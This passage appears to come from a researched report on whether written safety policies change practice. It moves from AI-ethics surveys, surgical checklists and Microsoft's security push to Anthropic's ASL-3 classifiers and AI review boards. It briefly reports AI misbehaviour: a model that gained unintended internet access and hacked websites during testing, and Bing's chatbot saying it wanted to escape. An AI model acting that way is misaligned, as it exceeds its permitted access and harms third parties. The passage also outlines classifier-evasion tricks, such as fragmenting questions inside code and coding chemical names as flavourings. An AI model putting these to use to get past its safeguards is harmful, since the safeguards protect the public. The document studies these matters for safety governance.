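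Written rules appear twice in these accounts, with different results. One interviewee quoted the organization's code of ethics while trying to get a project stopped or better funded. The same person said that when they raised an ethics concern, a director told them their career in that field was "pretty much over". Another respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use, which an employee could rely on without persuading anyone that the project was wrong. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea that a specific entitlement is more useful in a dispute than a general principle.

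All four studies rely on people's accounts of their own workplaces, and three of them focused on people who already cared about ethics. They are good evidence of how rules fail, but not of how often they do.

### Newer studies of AI developers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, which show practice becoming more formal. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and when others did, it was often after a public incident or because one person pushed for it. From about 2023, studies describe established testing procedures, specialist jobs and, for some staff, performance targets that include documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

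Company policies may have caused some of the change in practice. In several studies, practitioners said they first realized the subject mattered when their employer introduced a policy on it. But Deng and colleagues also found that greater awareness did not always change people's priorities. In finance, healthcare and human resources, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal commitment, but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, so the review is much stronger evidence that practice changed than that written policies caused the change.

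*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) studied product managers, who decide much of what a software team works on. It drew on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product roles in several countries and many industries, including manufacturing and retail. In the survey, 77% said that not knowing what responsible use of AI looks like was a challenge. About 47% said they took steps to protect data privacy, which one person can do with little effort, and only 14% did adversarial testing or red-teaming.

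Engineers in earlier studies thought product managers had the power to decide. But the managers said they carried out standards set higher up, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with safety. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues", much like the AI agents that left problems to others in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment. Another said that promotions depended on shipping products.

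Smith and colleagues found that people whose organizations had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey. The association was largest for adversarial testing, which the paper describes as up to fourteen times more likely. That figure is an odds ratio of 14.44, which exaggerates the difference in probability. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply that about 43% of people with one did, about nine times the rate.

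The direction of cause is also uncertain. Each respondent reported both the policy and the practices, and a company that already takes testing seriously may be more likely to write a policy and tell its staff about it. The analysis controlled for company size and industry, but that doesn't remove this problem.

Other recent surveys are less relevant to whether rules change decisions. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in AI roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with ethical principles varied. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that in a Norwegian-led 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. None of the newer studies focuses on people working under a safety framework at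 a leading AI lab, so evidence about what makes such a rule work must come from elsewhere.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers an unusually clear comparison because hospitals in different places adopted much the same rule and researchers counted deaths before and after. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and check whether the patient has had antibiotics.

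In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied the checklist's introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries, following 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after. The researchers told each hospital where its existing practice fell short, and local teams introduced the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance.

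From July 2010, Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they soon reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures from the three months before adoption with 106,370 from the three months after, at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
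|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both improvements in the eight-hospital study were statistically significant, but neither of Ontario's was. In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the earlier study but leaves room for a smaller benefit.

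The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that staff had probably not really used the checklist. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, found good evidence of this problem at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. Observers watched 142 operations and found that teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13 checks in that part, and no team carried out all of them. If Ontario's hospitals were similar, their staff were recording compliance with a rule they didn't follow.

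Another possibility is that Ontario's surgeons did use the checklist but were already taking most of its steps, which would leave less to gain. In the eight-hospital study, the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this drop was not statistically significant on its own. The study may also overstate the benefit, because it had no comparison group and staff knew that researchers were watching.

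A stronger test suggests that the checklist can help in a rich country. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that introduced it in a random order across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Ontario's disappointing result is therefore a reason to doubt that mandatory reporting is enough to get the benefit, not proof that the checklist is useless.

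### Microsoft's security push

Microsoft's experience is closer to that of an AI lab, because its rule applied to software engineers with products to ship. In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in its server software. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, then chairman, sent staff a memo telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. On its own, the memo was much like an ethics charter, because it set a priority but no test or deadline.

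Within weeks, the Windows division stopped work on new features. *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2003), by Michael Howard and Steve Lipner, who worked on security at Microsoft, reports that the company trained about 8,500 people, then had them spend around two months looking for weaknesses. Designers wrote threat models, which set out how someone might attack each part of the system. Developers reviewed old code, testers tried to break it, and teams switched off features that most customers didn't need.

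Microsoft then made the one-off effort routine. From 2004, it required most products that handled personal data or connected to the internet to follow its Security Development Lifecycle, which included regular training, threat models, tools that scan code for known mistakes, and a final review by security specialists before release. The scanning tools would flag a dangerous function even if the developer had never read Gates's memo.

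Jeff Jones, a Microsoft security strategist, reported in *Windows Vista One Year Vulnerability Report* (2008) that Windows XP had 119 disclosed vulnerabilities in its first year, while Windows Vista, the first desktop version to go through the whole process, had 66. Such counts depend on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. Security research had grown between the two releases, which would make Vista's lower figure more impressive, but Vista also had fewer users at first, which may have made it a less attractive target.

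Counting flaws also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. The security push for Windows Server 2003 failed to find the flaw that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003. Yet the worm did not infect that version, which Microsoft credited to a protection its developers had added when they compiled the code. A simple count includes the missed flaw but doesn't reflect the benefit of that protection.

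The numbers also can't separate the effect of the memo from the effect of the worms, which had angered customers and might have forced similar changes anyway. The same problem arises with OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. The Microsoft case does show that a general instruction from the top can turn into training, tools and release criteria within a few years. But the change didn't last by itself. In 2024 a US government review board investigated a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email systems and found the company's security culture inadequate. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff once again to put security first.

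### Which conditions carry over to AI labs

Microsoft gave its developers two months to work mainly on finding security problems, whereas the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had to fit their requests around launch dates. An AI lab can also set aside time, as OpenAI did on a small scale when it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. But Microsoft dominated the market for desktop operating systems in 2002, so it lost few customers by releasing late. AI labs have close rivals, which makes long halts harder to sustain.

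A rule is also more likely to be followed if work cannot continue until someone has followed it. This is easier to arrange in AI labs than in hospitals, because a lab can program its systems to block a training run unless monitoring is on, while a surgeon can still operate without following the rule. Human approval becomes a formality more easily than an automated check does, as the accounts of Google's privacy team suggest, especially when reviewers see a product late and don't want to delay it. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that reviews went better when they happened early in the design.

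AI safety policies can only partly match the clear instructions used in software and surgery. Microsoft's tools could flag a specific line of code, and a surgical team knows whether it has confirmed a patient's name. Capability thresholds are more definite than "be responsible", but applying them still takes judgement, and a team under pressure can settle on the convenient answer.

Someone independent also has to check the records against the work. The children's hospital's records looked perfect until observers entered the operating room. This should be easier at AI labs in one respect, because their systems can log which tests ran and which safeguards were on, while a hospital has to rely on staff ticking boxes. Access is harder, because outside assessors see these logs only if the company lets them.

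Support from senior leaders mattered at Microsoft and was associated with more testing in Smith and colleagues' survey. The leaders of AI labs can provide it too, but they also set the release dates. Microsoft's leaders had a commercial reason to maintain that support, because computer worms were harming its customers. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the lab's customers, so customers may push less hard for protection against that.

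Feedback about whether a rule works is the condition that carries over worst to AI labs. Hospitals can count deaths and Microsoft could count vulnerabilities, however imperfectly. A lab can count the attacks that get past its filters, but it can't count the catastrophes that its safeguards prevented. Bromley and Powell expected people in this situation to follow rules that achieve little. Researchers needed records of more than 200,000 operations to find that near-universal checklist use in Ontario had not brought the expected benefit, and no AI lab will have comparable data on catastrophic harm.

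## A launch requirement that created engineering work

An AI company can make its safety rules harder to skip by announcing that it won't release a sufficiently dangerous model until certain safeguards are in place. Staff who want the release then have a reason to finish the safeguards, and falling short would embarrass the company. People who design safety policies call this kind of public requirement a forcing function, because it makes a company finish safety work it would otherwise have postponed.

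A requirement counts as a forcing function only if the company would otherwise have built the safeguard later or not at all. The best-documented candidate is the set of ASL-3 protections Anthropic activated when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The fullest account of what happened inside Anthropic comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, joined full-time in January 2025, and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He also led the February 2026 rewrite of the policy and published his account the day the new version came out. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has a stake in the company's reputation. He mainly claims that Anthropic's models resist misuse for chemical and biological weapons better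 than they would have without something very like the policy.

### From a requirement to a research priority

The policy required ASL-3 models to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The main obstacle was jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to ignore its limits. Making a weapon takes many steps over a long period, so one leaked answer would help an attacker very little. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across a whole field of dangerous questions.

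Karnofsky says researchers prioritized classifiers, the smaller models that screen questions and answers, largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks. They published their method in January 2025. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, Anthropic decided that its next and most advanced model would have the new protections whether or not tests showed it needed them.

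Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of those tests, but Anthropic had not established that it crossed the threshold. When Anthropic activated the protections, it explained that its policy also applies the stricter standard when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required proof of danger first, engineers might not have started work on the protections by then.

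### How the classifiers work and what they cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of what the filter should block and allow. They used a language model to generate many example questions and answers in each category, then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checked what the user typed, and the other checked the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through. When Anthropic first used the classifiers with Opus 4, they covered only biological weapons.

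The research version needed 23% more computing power than the model alone and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the extra computing and the refusals made it less practical to use.

The researchers also describe two ways to get past the classifiers. An attacker could scatter a dangerous question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the input classifier received only harmless fragments. Or the attacker could have the model answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with food flavourings, which a classifier without access to the question couldn't detect. Such tricks tend to make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the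 researchers because it suggested that someone could find a third that weakened the model less.

The first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used more compute. The next design added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. The table compares these designs by the number of serious weaknesses that paid attackers found. A weakness counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

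| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.19 |

The second row has only two weaknesses, so its apparent advantage over the first row could easily be chance. The fall in cost is much more certain.

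The final version in the paper reduced the compute needed for the first stage by using a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. This cut the compute required to less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's. If the original 23% is a fair baseline, the latest design adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model. In a trial on live traffic that didn't block anything, it flagged one in 2,000 exchanges. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. That is good evidence that the design is strong, but not proof, because experts outside the bounty programme fully beat the two-stage version with a lot of effort and automated tools, even though nobody in the programme had.

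### The work outside the research team

A classifier that works well in a research paper doesn't protect anyone until the company runs it on every product. Karnofsky thinks the policy had much of its effect during deployment, because that work depended on people in many departments who had other priorities and sometimes disagreed about what was dangerous.

Production engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and affordable, and update them whenever researchers improved the classifiers. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Some customers, such as biology researchers, could have good reasons for an exemption, so Anthropic set up a way to vet organizations and lift particular restrictions for them while still monitoring their use. Anthropic also had to persuade the companies that sell Claude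 on their own platforms to run the same classifiers under the same rules.

The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that could weaken the protections, and met regularly with staff in the departments involved. Karnofsky advised teams on what the standard required. Unlike the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, people doing this work at Anthropic could point to a goal the company's leaders had publicly endorsed, and could take disputes to a senior officer.

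A published description of the safeguards also affected later arguments. Karnofsky says that when colleagues proposed a new exemption or a change to the filters, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update. The ACM experiment could not have detected this use of a written document.

Karnofsky is unsure whether protection against this one kind of misuse deserved so much effort. He claims that the policy made the company do the work, which could be true even if the time would have been better spent on something else.

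### Security work and its side effects

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect model weights against most would-be thieves. A year before activation, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) predicted that this would mean "changing every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". The company's security staff worked with researchers on how to add controls without slowing their work.

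By May 2025, Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. Employees could run only approved software on their work computers. Changes to sensitive code needed extra reviews, and anyone who wanted access to the weights needed a second person's approval. Many of these measures were standard at other security-conscious companies, so Anthropic might have adopted them anyway as it grew.

In a more unusual measure, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them through a narrow connection, which gives the company a chance to notice. Copying one terabyte at 10 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours. To set the limits, engineers first had to find out what data was leaving and why, and Anthropic says this also helped it detect other threats.

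Karnofsky considers the security results mixed. He thinks the policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff sooner, which was good. He thinks it also led those staff to concentrate on the model weights and on outbound data, which may not have been the best use of their time, and he worries that the company neglected routine security as a result. Anthropic's later plans partly support this concern. One of its main goals for 2027 is to fix a long list of ordinary weaknesses, because security depends on "the strength of the weakest link".

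In 2024, Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees worked in areas related to security and that it expected the share to grow. A year later it reported 5.2%, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range in the ASL-3 standard. The company may have changed how it counted, and it was growing quickly, so the number of security staff could have risen while their share fell. Still, the 8% share in 2024 suggests that the 5% minimum wasn't what made the company hire security staff.

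Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against technically skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, while others thought such people were outside its scope. Karnofsky considers the broader goal unrealistic in the time available, and he thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower one even without its limits on outbound data. Eight days before activating ASL-3, the company amended a footnote in the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Engineers could therefore have worked towards "ASL-3 security" for months with different ideas of when they would be finished.

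### Where the safeguards were missing

Anthropic has disclosed several failures to follow its own policy. Besides the late tests and missing test techniques of the first year, its October 2024 review listed two smaller failures. Anthropic had replaced a test of how well models work on their own without updating the policy to match, and it had not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. In response, it improved how it tracked compliance and made the policy more flexible, in part by doubling the interval between tests to six months.

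Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in August 2026, in the second of its periodic risk reports. The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biological weapons classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms these contractors used from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the new protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

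The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were meant to stop. The ASL-3 standard allowed Anthropic to reduce safeguards for trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent protection. Based on what Anthropic reported, the contractor platforms fell well short of that.

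When Anthropic found the gap, it had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

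In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had used a flaw that had existed for several weeks to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two of those weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

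The eleven-month gap looks like the unplanned kind of decoupling that Crilly and colleagues found in some multinational companies. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The launch requirement had made people work hard on the products they checked before a launch, but had no effect on a system that nobody had thought to check. Because the same setting turned off the logs, the company's usual records showed no sign of the problem.

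Anthropic did publish all this, including a correction to its earlier estimate of the risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was grateful for the candour and said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He was less impressed by the company's ability to notice problems. He points out that during testing a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. He says Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

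Outsiders have alleged at least one breach that Anthropic has not listed among its failures. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company gave launch partners access to Mythos weeks before publishing the risk discussion its policy required. This would be a breach only if giving partners access counts as a "public release", a term the policy does not define.

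### Why ASL-4 did not have the same effect

Anthropic's policy described a further level of protection, ASL-4, for more dangerous models. Karnofsky says preparing for it never produced the urgency that ASL-3 did.

Anthropic had a good idea of what it needed to build for ASL-3, and engineers could measure their progress by tracking successful jailbreaks, wrongly blocked requests and the cost of running the filters. The company had left ASL-4 largely undefined, but staff understood it to mean protecting the weights, and perhaps the filters too, against attackers backed by a government. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without stopping AI development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. Teams could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope they wouldn't need to meet the standard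 soon.

ASL-3 succeeded where ASL-4 failed because engineers knew how to start on ASL-3 and could expect to finish it. Anthropic had also tied ASL-3 to a particular launch, so each team could work back from a date. ASL-4 being further away doesn't explain its failure very well. Anthropic activated ASL-3 20 months after publishing its first policy, and in early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years.

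Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He originally helped set the goals by asking what would make the risk low, and he now thinks this approach was a mistake when it produced goals nobody could meet. An impossible requirement can also do harm, because it gives people an incentive to conclude that a model hasn't reached the threshold. The company removed its commitment to pause in the same rewrite.

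A less charitable explanation is that the requirement may have changed Anthropic's work only while the burden was modest. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and when the next level looked burdensome, it changed the policy. Both explanations fit the facts, and they overlap considerably because whether a goal counts as achievable depends on how much the company is willing to give up for it.

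### Whether Anthropic would have done it anyway

Karnofsky's claim about what Anthropic "would not have" achieved depends on how well protected its models would have been without the policy, which nobody observed. He is well informed about the later stages, but he joined full-time in the month the first classifier paper appeared, so he had less opportunity to see how the research began. His account also supports the changes he was announcing, because if ASL-3 worked by being achievable, that is an argument for replacing ASL-4 with easier goals. But he also reports failures and doubts that a purely promotional account would have left out.

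Timing provides some of the best support for his claim. In the May 2024 post, eight months before the first classifier paper, Anthropic wrote that it planned to meet the ASL-3 standard by expanding research on classifiers. It also said that the policy had shaped discussions about headcount and project schedules, and that many teams' recent objectives had come directly from it. The company therefore could not have invented the connection after the paper came out to make the policy look successful.

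However, this is still the company's own account, as is its February 2026 statement that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". That statement appeared on the same day as Karnofsky's account and announced the policy he had led. Cunningham and colleagues, who helped build the classifiers, give the danger of such weapons as the reason to defend against jailbreaks, and a company could respond to that danger without a written policy. An account from an engineer who had no part in writing the policy would be more persuasive, as would planning documents showing that a team gave the work higher priority because of ASL-3.

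Other companies have also built filters to block help with biological weapons, possibly because any leading lab would do so once its models became capable enough. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of it, so their filters may also result from their own policies or from Anthropic's example. Companies without a framework would make a better comparison, though they tend to differ from Anthropic in other ways, including how much their founders worry about catastrophe.

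Anthropic had other reasons to act. A weapon made with Claude's help would be a disaster for the company as well as for the victims, and would probably lead to lawsuits and new regulation. But these motives were weaker in 2024 and 2025 than they may now appear. California did not pass its frontier AI law until September 2025, four months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. Meanwhile, the filters used computing power and annoyed paying customers, which gave product teams an immediate reason to want weaker ones.

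Anthropic would probably have built a biological weapons filter without the policy. The policy more plausibly affected how strong the filter was, how many products it covered, and when the company switched it on. The timing is the hardest of these to explain without the policy, because Anthropic accepted the extra computing and refusals for Opus 4 before it had concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections. The policy may matter less now, because engineers have reduced the extra computing to around 1% and refusals to one exchange in 2,000, so the company has little to gain by switching the filters off.

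### Dated goals in place of launch conditions

Anthropic has tried to keep the benefits of the forcing function while giving up the threat to delay a launch. Since February 2026, its policy has required the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) writes that many of the goals require different departments to work together, and that it hopes announcing them will have the same effect as ASL-3. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap.

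Karnofsky expects this to work because missing a public goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He thinks people acted mainly because everyone knew the leadership supported the goal, rather than because of the old threat of a delay. Outsiders have been more sceptical. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, notes that the goals are not binding, but also that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) expected the roadmap to have some influence but saw nothing in it likely to constrain the company in an important way.

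Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) and the roadmap itself record how the first goals turned out. Anthropic awarded all of these grades to itself.

| Goal | Target date | Result reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| List what a research environment under extreme security would need, and estimate the cost | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
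| Publish proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Achieved |
| Check that training matches the published principles for Claude's behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Build an internal system that finds ways past the weapons filters as well as bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these goals is the most impressive because Anthropic could have failed to meet it, and had said in advance that it was only moderately confident. It tested the system on eight questions against each of three generations of its classifiers, and compared the results with the best human attack. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It did in one or two days what took bounty hunters weeks or months. Other goals were much more likely to be met. For example, Anthropic was already "highly confident" that it would finish the report on customer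 data.

In one case, Anthropic effectively said that publishing a goal would make no difference. After finishing the data report, it started a major project to change how it keeps data. It declined to set a public deadline because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions".

Anthropic can easily move a roadmap deadline. In May 2026, ten days before its goal on extreme security was due, the company postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on ordinary security weaknesses instead. This was sensible if Karnofsky is right that the company had neglected those weaknesses, and Anthropic met the new date. But a team that falls behind under the roadmap has to publish an explanation, whereas under the old policy it was supposed to hold up a model if a required safeguard was late.

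## Internal review boards and the pressure of release dates

When a safeguard is late or a test result is worrying, someone inside the company has to decide whether to delay the model. Many AI companies give part of that decision to an internal review body, meaning a board, committee or officer that must examine a model or product before release.

Some review bodies only give advice, and whoever runs the launch can go ahead against it. Others must approve the launch, although a more senior executive can often overrule them. The strongest have a veto that nobody responsible for the launch can overturn. Companies call all of these "review", so it is hard to tell a committee's power from its name.

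A review body that changes engineering work by holding it up has to meet four conditions:

1. Teams cannot ship a product without submitting it.
2. The review starts before the company has fixed the release date.
3. The reviewers can refuse.
4. Their refusal survives an appeal to senior management.

The condition about dates is the least strict. A board can still refuse to approve a launch after the company has announced it, but refusing then is far more disruptive.

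A board that fails some of these conditions can still have influence, because advice sometimes persuades people, and engineers who expect a hard review may fix a problem before anyone asks. The number of refusals therefore doesn't show how much influence a board has, since one that has never refused anything could be powerless or so demanding that teams only bring it finished work.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

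Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board well before either company published a safety framework. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them on several models, including GPT-4. A model that reached certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into another product.

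In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new chatbot in its Bing search engine with users in India. Few people elsewhere noticed until February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported that it appeared to be the same chatbot users in India had met.

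The safety board had not approved the Indian test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's research on OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft's own response is better evidence. When a former OpenAI employee described the test to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4. After investigating further, it said that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model, and confirmed that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

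Microsoft changed its story, which suggests that even its spokespeople could not easily find out what the company had tested. The people running a small experiment inside an existing product may not have seen it as a deployment. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms went unreviewed in a similar way.

People can also disagree about whether a new version of a model needs a new review. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) relates Hagey's finding that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review was defensible but objects to the alleged lie about it.

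The dispute came up again in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that this was true. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports. Because his answer rested on that assumption, it is not evidence for the allegation.

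### What OpenAI's directors knew

A company's directors can enforce a review only if they know what the reviewers decided. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023, says its directors often did not know. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one.

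In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left the directors with almost no way to judge how well those processes worked. She also said that they had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and she repeated under oath in 2026 that they had learned of it through social media, according to the Daily Journal.

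OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about the podcast (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Two directors who joined later, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, did reply to an earlier article by Toner and her former colleague Tasha McCauley. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which they said rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had made it necessary to replace Altman (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). Their reply addresses why the board fired him but doesn't settle whether he told the directors the truth about the three approvals.

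Toner voted to fire Altman and has an interest in justifying it. Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported her account by saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release, but Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss because she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, yet she testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony supports Toner's general description of Altman but not the specific claim about the approvals, which the safety board's records could confirm or refute.

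The directors may also have asked too few questions. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, then finding that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily people could get around its limits. The safety board was also still working out how to test. At the 2026 trial, Toner described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

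### Testing after the company has set the date

OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework was GPT-4o, in spring 2024. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party celebrating the model. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report the Sun Journal carried, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

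A member of the preparedness team gave the newspaper a more favourable account. He agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was long enough to complete the tests. He had seen the problem coming and spoken to Murati and other leaders in April, and they had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the results were alarming. The team held dry runs in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

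OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The two accounts agree on the main facts but differ over whether a week was enough, which is hard to judge from outside. Employees had expected the model to pass, so the tests may have been adequate for this model while still showing that the schedule took priority.

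The fallback plan was a sensible way to reduce the pressure, because the reviewers could reject the new version without cancelling the launch. But it would have helped only with problems testers could find in a week. The framework also seems to have had some effect on the work, since the team probably wouldn't have organized such elaborate tests without it.

A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, according to Windows Central, and one source called the newer pace "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it was confident in its methods.

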